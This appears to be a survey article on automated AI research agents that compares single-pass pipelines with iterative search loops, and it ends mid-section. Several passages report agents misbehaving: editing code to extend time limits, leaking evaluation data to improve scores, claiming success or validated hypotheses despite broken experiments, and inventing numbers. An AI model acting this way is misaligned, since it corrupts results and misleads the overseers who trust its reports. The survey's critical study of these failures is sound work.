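# Automated scientific research by AI agents: single-pass pipelines and iterative refinement loops

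## What is an automated research agent, and when does it count as iterative?

An automated research agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that carries out scientific research with little or no human direction. Given a goal, it can propose a hypothesis, write the code to test it, run the experiment and write up the result. Most current agents work on machine learning, where an experiment is a program and the whole cycle can run on computers. Some agents go through the cycle once, from idea to paper, while iterative agents use what they measure to decide what to try next. Designers of iterative agents tend to argue, plausibly, that this is closer to how research is really done. It is harder to tell whether iteration produces better results than spending the same money on many unconnected attempts.

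*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines a research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This excludes a chatbot that a person prompts step by step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also revise their hypotheses in light of results, so a program that writes a research paper may not qualify.

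An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model act. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the scaffold a harness and note that a model invoked once is not an agent but becomes one when run in a loop with tools and memory. The scaffold also determines what information the model receives before each new proposal, so two agents with the same model can differ greatly in how much they use their own results.

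The work has roughly five stages: hypothesis, implementation, experiment, analysis and report. The exact number isn't important. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts eight, running from idea generation to posters and slides. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) settled on 23. Its 12-stage prototype packed too much into single model calls, which produced poor intermediate work whose flaws grew in later stages. Versions with more than 30 stages put too much effort into rebuilding context at every step.

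### One experiment, run once and then in a loop

Take an agent whose task is to lower the loss of a small language model. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The agent starts with a working training script that reaches a loss of, say, 3.30. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

In a single pass, the agent proposes that raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training will help. It edits the script, trains the model, gets 3.32, and writes a report saying that the change didn't help. This is a legitimate negative result, but the agent does nothing further with it. If the script had crashed, the agent would have had no result to report.

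The smallest addition is feedback that changes the code but not the hypothesis. If the script runs out of memory, for example, the agent reads the error message, fixes the script and runs it again. Some bugs don't crash the program, though. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes an agent's study of sea-surface temperatures in which reviewing sub-agents found an error in how the code handled calendar years. The program had run, but the error had made its confidence intervals meaningless.

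Feedback can also change the experiment. Our agent finds that the loss was still falling steeply when training stopped, suspects that the peak learning rate was too low, raises it and gets 3.27. It is still testing the same idea, but under better conditions. If four or five such variations had all failed, it might have dropped the gradual start and tried a deeper, narrower network instead, and the feedback would then have changed the idea itself.

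When a sub-hypothesis fails in *YouRA* (2026), the system can retry within the same hypothesis, continue with the limitation documented, or go back and redesign the hypothesis. *PaperClaw* (2026) keeps a map of hypotheses, marks each one as supported, refuted or inconclusive, and extends the map based only on those measured verdicts. Revising a hypothesis after criticism but before an experiment is different, because no measurement prompts the change. In the sea-temperature study, the proposed hypothesis twice failed a formal review, so the system returned to the literature, added 15 sources and revised the hypothesis.

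Reviewing a draft report can also lead the agent to do more research. Suppose the agent writes that the deeper network is reliably better, and a reviewing model objects that the agent trained it only once. The agent then trains it three more times and rewrites the claim. *AppliedScientist* (2026) uses a similar process. An AI reviewer reads only the current manuscript, and its comments prompt new code, experiments and text, while the manuscript's central contribution stays the same. The developers compare this with a version that gets the same fixed self-review prompt every round. This is a sensible control because some of the benefit might come simply from another round of work.

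Finally, an agent can save its results in a memory. An agent that starts on a larger model next month could then read that the gradual start failed and skip it. *pAI/MSc* (2026) cites AgentRxiv, a sort of preprint server for research agents, as a system in which later runs retrieve earlier runs' reports. Memory is also useful within a long run. The agent in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) records failures in files, so that later steps can start from the evidence instead of rediscovering it.

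Single-pass pipelines and iterative loops differ by degree. A pipeline goes from idea to report in a fixed order, and its results don't change the idea, even if it repairs a crash along the way. In a loop, the agent uses measured results to choose what to try next. An agent that only adjusts settings is somewhere in between.

Real systems often combine single-pass and iterative features. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that takes each project through ideation, planning, experiment and writing, with checks between stages that can trigger a retry. Kong and colleagues report that it produced 100 papers in 228 hours. When a clean experiment refutes a hypothesis, FARS can write a negative-result paper, but this leaves the original idea unchanged. *Claw AI Lab* (2026), by contrast, presents its system as a closed loop in which coding failures and experimental results can alter earlier plans.

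Labels like "closed loop" deserve some suspicion. Ding and colleagues rated nine of 24 runnable systems as closed-loop. Seven of the nine only re-ran their steps mechanically, and for an eighth the only evidence of validation was the developers' own claim. The only system whose loop included an externally validated check predates language-model agents. These ratings are rough, since the survey's two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about whether a system's code was public. Still, it is safer to ask which decisions a bad result can change than to rely on the developers' label.

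### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose the looping agent ends at a loss of 3.15 and the single-pass agent at 3.32. This shows very little about whether iterating helped, because the looping agent may have had forty trials and the single-pass agent only one. A trial is one proposed change that the agent implements, runs and scores. Forty unrelated guesses might have found a change just as good.

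The natural control is best-of-N, which means making N independent attempts and keeping the one that scores best. It can be surprisingly strong. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), the task was to improve how a combinatorial problem is formulated for a solver. A single prompt improved 64 of 150 test instances, while taking the best of five independent answers improved 101. An agent that diagnosed and repaired its own attempts had no clear advantage over independent sampling with the same number of candidates. If the agent had been compared only with the single prompt, the gain from making more attempts would have looked like a gain from feedback.

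The two sides also need the same budget, the limit on what a run may consume, and there are several ways to count it. Trials are easy to count but hide differences in price, because an agent that rereads a long history before each proposal pays for all that reading. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, count both dollars and model calls, and work out what follows when an attempt either succeeds or fails. If one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, then a budget of C dollars buys C/c attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is

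(1 − p)^(C/c).

With a large enough budget, the best method to repeat is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is its cost. Suppose a single model call costs 10 cents and works 5% of the time, while an agent run costs a dollar and works 35% of the time. The agent run is seven times as likely to work as one call, but ten calls cost the same dollar and have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

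Dong and Shigida found this pattern on 216 competitive programming problems, where independent calls solved more than agents did at equal cost. I wouldn't assume the same holds for research without further evidence. The programming problems are self-contained, and in research an experiment may cost far more than the model call used to propose it.

Best-of-N also needs some way of telling which attempt is best. A verifier is a program or procedure outside the agent's control that scores a result. In the running example, it is the code that computes the loss, provided the agent can't edit it. (Chen and colleagues use the word more strictly, for checks that come with a guarantee of soundness.)

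*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the verifier matters. Three models had five independent attempts at each of 89 computer-terminal tasks. The average success rate rose from 68.2% to 72.3% when a model picked its own best attempt, and from 67.6% to 82.0% when the tasks' unit tests were used to pick it.

That second figure is less reliable because the same tests were used to select the answer and to grade it. Researchers therefore distinguish between a validation score, which the agent sees while it searches, and a test score, which comes from data they hold back until the end. After forty trials, the lowest validation loss partly reflects a lucky fit to the validation text. Selection can also miss the best candidate, as it often did in the constraint-model experiments, where the system chose among candidates using only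 three training instances.

Even when a loop wins a fair comparison, the result doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. An ablation tests this by removing one part and measuring what changes. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that periodically splits into parallel branches, continues from the best one, and clears its chat history while keeping its files. Across 11 tasks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the full method averaged 0.71, branching alone 0.57, clearing the history alone 0.55, and an ordinary continuous run 0.45. Each part helped on its own, and the two together helped more. The gain from clearing the history is some evidence against the idea that an agent should always carry its whole past forward.

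A fair test of iteration keeps the model, starting code, verifier and budget the same and changes only the feedback. It also repeats the runs, because a comparison of two single runs can depend heavily on chance. Cai and colleagues started eight identical agents on one task, and the agents' final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0.

A comparison can meet most of these conditions and still test something else. Cai and colleagues' main comparison holds the model, tools, prompt and total spending fixed, at roughly $60 to $1,000 per run depending on the task. It compares one long run with the best of four runs that each get a quarter of the budget. But in all of these runs, the agent follows what the paper, citing Andrej Karpathy, calls the autoresearch loop and learns from its own scores, so the comparison is between one long loop and several shorter ones.

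*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) better isolates the effect of feedback, on a task much like the running example. One search produced 80 ideas per round for three rounds, using earlier results to inform later ideas. The control sampled up to 240 ideas independently from the same model. The two performed about equally in the first round, and the search with feedback was ahead from the second round on. The comparison matched the number of ideas, but the dollar costs may still have differed.

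### From early discovery programs to language-model agents

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program, inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. AM explored mathematical concepts in the 1970s, and its successor EURISKO extended the approach to other fields, including microchip design. BACON looked for equations that fit numerical data and rediscovered forms of known scientific laws. These programs searched for hypotheses, but people generally supplied the data. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) observed in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that most discovery programs still did not run their own experiments or feed the results back into their models.

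The Robot Scientist project was both automated and iterative. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) described a system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments, ran them with a laboratory robot, discarded the hypotheses that the data contradicted, and began again. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the system chose experiments to minimise the total cost of working out which gene did what. Always picking the cheapest experiment cost three times as much, and picking at random cost a hundred times as much. At this stage, though, the robot was reconstructing biology that its builders already knew.

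Adam, the project's robot from the end of 2005, sought new knowledge. It started from a logical model of yeast metabolism and looked for enzymes that yeast must have but that no known yeast gene accounted for. It then searched other organisms for genes that encode the same enzyme and hypothesized that similar yeast genes encode it too. To test each hypothesis, Adam used the model to predict which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain lacking that gene, grew the strain with and without them, and compared it with normal yeast. The results could then be used to update the model for another cycle.

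Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. Sparkes and colleagues report that manual experiments verified three of these conclusions and that a literature search found support for six more. According to *The Automation of Science* (2009), the work used 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth.

Adam's conclusion that a certain gene encoded the enzyme glutaminase was wrong, or at least premature. Adam drew it because the growth experiments came out as predicted. But the gene also has a known role in regulating metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so repeating the cycle within the same model would never have suggested the alternative.

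With language models, researchers no longer had to write down such a model in advance, and from 2024 agents such as The AI Scientist attempted the whole research process, from idea to paper. Kong and colleagues describe the systems of that year as mostly sequential pipelines, in which a weak idea or faulty code at one stage could pass unnoticed into the next. Systems from 2025 and 2026 added search over alternatives, shared memory and explicit critique because a single pass was brittle.

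## How does a single-pass pipeline turn an idea into a paper?

The AI Scientist is probably the best known of the 2024 pipelines. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built the first version at the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and several universities, and described it in *The AI Scientist*. It turned machine-learning ideas into finished papers for about $10 to $15 each. Its models are long out of date, so its failure rates are a poor guide to what agents can do today. Its design still matters because many later pipelines follow the same pattern.

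### From template to reviewed paper

A person first writes a template, which is a small working program for the system to modify. Lu and colleagues prepared three. One trained a small language model on text such as the works of Shakespeare. Another trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes. The third was for studying grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system independently on recommendation algorithms and spent about 15 hours preparing their template.

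Given a template and one or two example ideas, a language model writes about 50 more. It plans an experiment for each idea and scores it for interest, novelty and feasibility. The model then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. This filter is weak. In Beel and colleagues' test, it passed all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique.

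The system works on each surviving idea separately. Aider, an AI coding assistant, plans up to five experiments and edits the template to run them in order. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error and can try to fix the code up to four times. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the time limit as two hours per experiment. The system sometimes tried to extend such a limit by editing the code, when it should have made the experiment faster.

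After each experiment, Aider takes notes in a journal, and at the end it edits a plotting script to produce figures. It also writes a description of every figure, because this version can't look at images. Then it fills in a blank conference paper template section by section from the notes and figures, searches for papers to cite, cuts repetition and fixes typesetting errors.

Finally, a reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 real conference submissions. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But it accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%.

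Many ideas never became papers. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote the best papers of the four models tested, started with 154 ideas across the three templates. It rated 146 of them as novel, completed experiments for 83 and wrote papers on all 83. GPT-4o also started with 154, but only 69 got through the experiments and 45 became papers, because it often wrote typesetting code that didn't compile. A batch of about 50 ideas cost roughly $250 with Claude and $300 with GPT-4o. With the cheaper DeepSeek Coder it cost about $10, or some 33 cents per paper, but those papers often lacked sections or results. Even Claude's papers averaged only 3.4 to 4.1 from the automated reviewer, on a scale where human reviewers give accepted papers about 6.

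### Where results feed back and where they don't

The AI Scientist does use some of its results, most clearly when it repairs crashes. Aider also replans the next experiment after reading the results of the last one. In one run, the system was testing a diffusion model with separate branches for overall shape and fine detail. When early results were poor, it reworked the part of the network that balances the two branches. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) still describes the first version as strictly linear, because each code change builds on the experiment just before it. The second version replaced this chain with a tree search.

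How much the system adapted in practice is less clear. Beel and colleagues tracked the code over up to five rounds of editing and found that it grew by an average of 529 characters in the first round and by 118, 83, 66 and 21 in the next four. For four of the seven ideas that ran at all, the code barely changed after the first round. Character counts can miss a meaningful change to a single setting, but these edits don't suggest that the system rethought much.

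The pipeline had no feedback between ideas. In the original design, reviews of finished papers would go into the archive of ideas, which the model would read before proposing more. Lu and colleagues left this out of their runs and generated the whole batch of ideas first, so that they could run many in parallel. A later experiment might therefore test a kind of change that an earlier one had already shown to be useless.

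They noticed no drop in average review scores when they left this out. This is only weak evidence that the feedback hadn't been worth much, because the scores came from their own automated reviewer, and a few numbers from that reviewer may be poor guidance for choosing an idea.

### Six agents and four attempts

A more recent pipeline, described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), divided the work among six specialized agents. They all ran mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and passed files to one another through a shared folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments between the planning and evaluation stages, and later turned the outline into a full paper.

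| Agent | Works from | Produces | External review for refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea Generation | Two published papers | `idea.md` | Yes |
| Hypotheses Generation | The idea | `hypotheses.md` | Yes |
| Experiments Planning | The idea and hypotheses | `plan.md` and `agent.md` (instructions for Claude Code) | No |
| Experimental Output Evaluation | Code, logs and results | A verdict on the experiment, and later on whether there is enough for a paper | No |
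| Revision | A failed evaluation | A revised idea, revised hypotheses or a request for advice from another model | Yes |
| Paper Outlining | The results and earlier files | `paper_outline.md` | No |

The system wasn't purely linear, because three of the six agents refined their work in response to outside criticism and the Revision Agent could send a project back to an earlier stage. This rarely happened, since the researchers stopped most of the failed experiments themselves. They also chose which ideas to pursue, after consulting other language models and the people who wrote the source papers, and helped edit the final paper.

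Three of the four attempts failed. One was meant to train players of the cooperative card game Hanabi to communicate with unfamiliar partners. Claude Code kept installing an abandoned version of the game software, even after being told to use another, and the system wrote simplified code that it labelled a prototype.

Another attempt combined a planner with a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to actions. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the planned search method with a simpler one. The test environment was also too easy to show which method was better, since both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe. The third failure, which also involved world models, is the clearest example of an early mistake spreading.

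The successful attempt began as a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A model was expected to answer such prompts inconsistently. When the detector failed, the Revision Agent changed the research question to why it had failed. The resulting paper reported that the detector missed 85–98% of jailbreaks, mostly because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words. An experimental conference for AI-written research accepted the paper.

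Allowing a result to change the idea may have helped this attempt succeed. But the project also involved no model training, and Trehan and Chopra had picked it because it looked easy to carry out. They ran each idea only once or twice and did no ablations, so we can't tell from the four attempts which of these factors mattered.

Trehan and Chopra list six recurring kinds of failure. Models fell back on habits from their training data, as with the old Hanabi software, and drifted towards simpler methods when the planned one was difficult. In long sessions they forgot earlier decisions, so the coding agent invented training settings instead of looking up the agreed ones. They reported success despite obvious failures. They lacked the practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and they showed poor scientific taste, for example by judging a method on a single random seed.

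### How an early mistake travels down the chain

World models often learn by reconstructing every pixel of their input images. In the third failed attempt, the system proposed training a world model to reconstruct a separate vision-language model's representation of the image instead, which was intended to preserve what matters for the task. The baseline was Dreamer, an established agent that learns through a world model.

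The first mistake was in the plan, which assumed that Dreamer could learn from a fixed set of recordings, when it needs to keep collecting new experience as it trains. Then Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different software library because the prompt had mentioned modern practice. The rewritten version passed along placeholder rewards of zero instead of the real ones, so the part of Dreamer that learns to estimate future reward had nothing to learn from.

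The program kept running, so crash repair had nothing to fix. Training became unstable, the plots showed zeros, and the evaluation metrics became meaningless. A separate coding error stopped the new training objective from affecting the model, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. The baseline scored 95% below published results. The new method and the baseline were both broken, but the agent compared them anyway and announced that it had validated the hypothesis because the new method matched the baseline.

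The evaluation agent caught this and rated the implementation's fidelity as low, but by then the only remedy was to rebuild the whole experiment. Checking before the comparison that the rewritten baseline could reproduce its published score would have saved most of the work.

Crash repair can also create a silent error. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent whose program for calculating weather forecast errors crashed because of mismatched array shapes. The agent fixed one half of the formula, but the other half still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), so every absolute error came out about 1.41 times too large. Comparisons between forecasts still looked right because the same factor inflated every error, and the agent missed the mistake when it reviewed its own work.

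Even fairly reliable stages make an unreliable chain if later stages don't correct earlier errors. If each of five stages succeeds 85% of the time, the chain succeeds 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of the time. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested agents on discovery tasks with several dependent stages and found a similar decline. One model got the first stage right in 81–85% of completed attempts, but on the longest tasks it got the eighth stage right in only 38%. The later stages weren't inherently harder. On mid-length tasks, 203 completed attempts contained a mistake, and the first mistake came at stage one or two in 103 of them. Some mistakes may have come from a cap on response length, which could cut the model off at any stage.

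### What a single pass makes easier

The most obvious advantage of a single-pass pipeline is its low cost. Lu and colleagues' design allows five experiments with four repair attempts each, or at most 25 runs per idea, so a user can work out the worst case in advance. Beel and colleagues paid $42 in model fees for seven papers, or $6 each, and spent about three and a half hours of human work on each paper. However, four of the seven papers contained incorrect or invented numbers, so the cost per reliable finding may be higher.

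Single passes are also easy to run in parallel because no idea depends on another's result. Lu and colleagues could process a batch of about 50 ideas in roughly 12 hours on eight graphics processors. An agent that learns from each result has to wait for that result before proposing its next idea.

A fixed order also helps with auditing. Kong and colleagues point out that each stage's output becomes the next stage's input, so a person can trace a suspicious claim back through the results to the code and the plan. Iterative agents can keep equally good logs, but there is more history to read. In either case, the checker has to look at the right files. Trehan and Chopra found that their evaluation stage missed failures when it relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs.

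The last advantage is statistical, because a pipeline that tests one planned change and reports the result, good or bad, avoids the lucky scores that come from selecting the best of many trials. The AI Scientist has this advantage only in part, since it may run five experiments on one idea, and a user who generates 50 papers and reads only the highest-scoring ones reintroduces the selection. A score can also be untrustworthy without selection. On the language-modelling template, a few of the system's ideas improved their scores by leaking information about the text the model was supposed to predict.

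## How does an iterative agent choose its next experiment?

Before each trial, an iterative agent picks an earlier version of the code and decides what to change in it. The search policy is the rule for picking the version, and an operator is the action that turns that version into a new one. A search policy is often a few lines of ordinary code, while an operator usually relies on a language model, for example to fix a bug or improve the score.

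Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, wrote the loop in a form that fits most of these systems:

1. A language model receives the current base version and a summary of earlier trials, and writes a new version.
2. An evaluator runs the new version and returns a score.
3. The agent stores the new version with its score and a link to its parent.
4. The search policy picks the next base version from everything in storage.

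When the budget runs out, the agent returns the version with the best score. This requires an evaluator that can score each version regardless of the path that led to it. Otherwise, the agent couldn't safely restart from an earlier version.

### Greedy hill-climbing: autoresearch

The simplest search policy keeps one current best version and accepts a change only if it scores better. A well-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which gives a coding agent a small setup for training a language model on a single graphics processor. The agent can change anything in the file that contains the model and training code, but it may not touch the file that prepares the data and evaluates the model. The human user edits a third file, which contains plain-English instructions for the agent.

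The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Edit the training file to try an idea.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Measure the validation loss in bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text.
4. Keep the edit if the loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise restore the previous version.

If the program crashes, the agent attempts a limited number of repairs before abandoning the idea. Each experiment trains for five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The fixed time also makes very different changes comparable, because every model is judged on its performance after five minutes, even though a larger model completes less training in that time. The drawback is that the agent finds the best model for one particular machine, and the best model might be different on other hardware.

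Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces the chart of a run with 83 experiments, 15 of which the agent kept. One kept change halved the amount of text the model processed before each update, allowing more updates in five minutes. Another reduced how much earlier text some of the model's layers could use, from half of the full length to a quarter, and a later change cut it to an eighth. Repeating a change in this way is typical of hill-climbing, where the agent often goes further with a change that has just worked.

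*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session in which an agent lowered the loss by about 2.8%. One of its improvements was to regularise a group of parameters, which means discouraging them from growing too large. The people who had tuned the code for months had missed this.

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, describes a longer run in which the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. On nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how quickly Karpathy's open-source training code can match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight processors. The agent had done its experiments on a model with half as many layers, so the improvements weren't specific to the small model.

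The gain also looks too large to be luck. Seven identical runs of the previous record scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on the leaderboard's main test, and three scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes trained on less data but averaged 0.269, higher than the best of those seven.

Still, a person contributed more to the previous record. A user found a better training dataset, and switching to it accounted for most of a drop from about 2.76 to 2.02 hours. An agent running the public version of autoresearch couldn't have made that change, because it isn't allowed to edit the file that prepares the data.

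Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used the same loop to run 37 experiments overnight on an internal model and got a 19% performance gain. Lütke also used a variant on Liquid, Shopify's software for filling in web page templates, and Willison (2026) reports that Liquid became 53% faster at reading and rendering templates. Neither report includes a best-of-N control.

Traditional AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically tune a model's design and settings, usually searches options that a person has defined in advance. Karpathy's approach uses a different operator, a language model, which can rewrite any line of the program and use what it has read about similar problems. Some critics told Karpathy that his approach was just AutoML, and they had a point about the search policy, since hill-climbing is an old idea.

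Greedy agents also differ in whether they can look back at rejected changes. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six research agents to run with the same code editor and experiment runner. Their version of autoresearch carries forward only the current best code, so the model could propose a failed idea again. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop to build medical imaging models, with 30 rounds of up to half an hour each. Their agent undid every change that failed to improve the score, but it could read the record of all its attempts.

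The acceptance rule is harder to write when there is more than one score, because a change may improve one and worsen another. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan et al., 2026) asked a coding agent to design statistical models that predict well and that another language model can understand. The agent logs both scores for every attempt and uses the log to decide what to try next, which leaves much of the search policy to the language model's judgement.

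A strictly greedy agent can get stuck. In the running example, a deeper, narrower network might perform slightly worse than the current one at first because the learning rate doesn't suit it. The agent would undo the change before trying a better learning rate. To find the improvement, it would have to change the network and the learning rate in the same trial.

### Tree search: AIDE

AIDE, which Jiang and colleagues developed at Weco AI, keeps every version of a program as a node in a tree, linked to the version it came from. It has three operators. Drafting writes a new program from scratch, debugging repairs a broken one, and improving makes a single change to a working one, such as switching the optimizer. Limiting each improvement to one change makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in the score.

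The search policy works roughly as follows:

1. If there are fewer drafts than the user asked for, write another one.
2. Otherwise, with a set probability, pick a random broken version that has no descendants and try to repair it.
3. Otherwise, improve the working version with the best score.

*ConflictGuide* (2026), which used AIDE's search rules in a different project, reports a debugging probability of 0.5. It also kept AIDE's debugging depth limit of three, which stops the agent from using its whole budget on one broken program. If AIDE has nothing suitable to repair, it makes an improvement instead. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), AIDE writes a new draft if every existing version is broken.

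AIDE is greedier than the term "tree search" suggests. It always improves the best working version. When scores are fixed, the leader can't fall behind the second-place draft, so that draft gets no further attention. AIDE differs from autoresearch mainly in that it starts with several independent drafts and can return to broken code later. Returning to broken code could be quite useful, because a promising idea with a difficult bug isn't lost when the first repair fails.

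AIDE gives the model a summary of past attempts instead of the full logs, to keep prompts short. According to Jiang and colleagues, the summary includes scores, settings and debugging hints from across the tree. *SpecBench* (2026), which used AIDE to direct coding agents, describes the agent as seeing only the path from the root to the best version. An agent with that view can't learn from failures on other branches, even though they are still in the tree.

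### Staged search: the second AI Scientist

For the second version of The AI Scientist, Yamada and colleagues took the tree search from AIDE and divided it into four stages, each with its own goal and stopping rule. Zou and colleagues' version of the system also gives each stage a fixed share of the trials.

| Stage | Goal | Stops when | Share of trials in Zou and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
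| Preliminary investigation | Build a working prototype | The prototype runs | 10% |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Find good settings for the baseline | Training settles down and the code runs on at least two datasets | 20% |
| Research agenda | Test the main idea | The budget runs out | 50% |
| Ablation studies | Find out which parts matter | The budget runs out | 20% |

At each step, the system picks several versions and extends them in parallel. It picks a broken version to debug with a set probability, and otherwise picks a promising working one to improve. After each experiment, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the plots. If the model finds a problem, such as a misleading figure or a missing legend, the version counts as broken even if its code runs.

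The two systems also define "best" differently. AIDE compares a single number, whereas Yamada and colleagues ask a language model to weigh the scores, the course of training and the quality of the plots. This might help the system avoid a version with a good score but unstable training, but the language model's judgement may be wrong or inconsistent. Zou and colleagues replaced this step with simply picking the version with the best score.

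At the end of each stage, the system carries only one version forward and repeats its experiment with several random seeds so that it can report the average and spread of the results. Choosing one winner per stage narrows the search. A prototype that came second in the first stage might have been a better basis for the main idea, but later stages build only on the winner.

In Zou and colleagues' version, a language model also keeps a journal of successful and failed experiments, which goes into the prompt for the next piece of code. The journal can change what the agent tries, but not which version of the code it extends.

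### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is designed to use some trials on lower-scoring branches. In each cycle, the agent starts at the root of the tree and uses the formula below to choose one branch at a time until it reaches a version to extend. It creates one or more new versions from that one, scores them, and updates the average score of every branch on the path back to the root.

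In the most common variant, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), the agent picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n).

Here Q is the average score in the branch, n is the number of times the agent has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant set by the designer. The first term is larger for branches that have scored well. The second shrinks as n grows, so it is larger for branches that the agent has rarely tried. A neglected branch slowly gains on the others because N keeps rising while its own n stays the same. If c is zero, the agent chooses the branch with the highest average score.

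AIRA, an earlier agent from Meta, uses this method. It estimates the value of new code by running it and taking its validation score, whereas a game-playing program may estimate the value of a position by playing the rest of the game at random. Zou and colleagues explain that AIRA rescales scores to a common range because the same value of c could otherwise mean almost no exploration on one task and far too much on another.

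Averages don't suit research perfectly, because a researcher usually wants the single best version. A branch with one excellent result and several poor ones can have a worse average than a branch with only mediocre results.

### Evolutionary search: AlphaEvolve and its relatives

Evolutionary search keeps a population of versions and selects several of them as parents for new ones. Mutation changes one parent, while crossover combines two. In the running example, one parent might have a better learning-rate schedule and the other a deeper network, and crossover would try to put both in the same program. Older evolutionary algorithms often made random edits or swapped pieces of code. In recent systems, a language model reads the parents and writes the new version, which is more likely to run.

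Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is the best-known example. Earlier systems of this kind evolved single short functions, but according to *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), AlphaEvolve can work on codebases with many files. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system then takes programs from its database, uses language models to modify them, evaluates the results, and adds the best correct programs back.

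The method suits problems whose answers a program can check quickly. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) mentions a follow-up project that applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematics problems, matching the best known result in many cases and sometimes improving on it.

AlphaEvolve isn't open source, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that AlphaEvolve's developers published few details about how its database works. OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation, builds its database with two techniques that those developers had named as inspirations.

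The first is MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid according to features such as their length and how much they differ from other programs. Each cell keeps only the best-scoring program found for it. A short program with a loss of 3.28 can stay in the grid even if a long one has a loss of 3.26, because the two belong in different cells. *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses the same technique to develop search-engine algorithms, argues that a search that always modified the best program would quickly stagnate. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open relative of AlphaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's results only when it used some form of MAP-Elites instead of a simple list of the top programs.

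The second technique divides the population into islands that evolve separately, and every so often copies the best programs on each island to its neighbours. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a guard against premature convergence, in which the whole population turns into variations on one early success.

OpenEvolve favours good programs when it picks a parent. In Zou and colleagues' version, it picks from a list of the best programs 70% of the time, at random from the current island 20% of the time, and from the current island with a bias towards better programs the remaining 10%. *GAE* (2026) adds that the prompt contains other high-scoring programs as well as the parent, so even a mutation can use ideas from elsewhere in the population.

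*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses a similar split. It keeps up to 25 programs on five islands, and 70% of the time it extends the best program on the current island. It also shows the model five programs for inspiration, always including the best one so far.

These methods take many trials. *Effective Harness Engineering* refers to hundreds or thousands of cycles, which is practical if a trial takes a second but not if it takes a day. Zou and colleagues allowed only 100 trials per run, so they had to adjust the population size and the timing of migration for the islands to have any real effect.

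### Choosing a parent by rank

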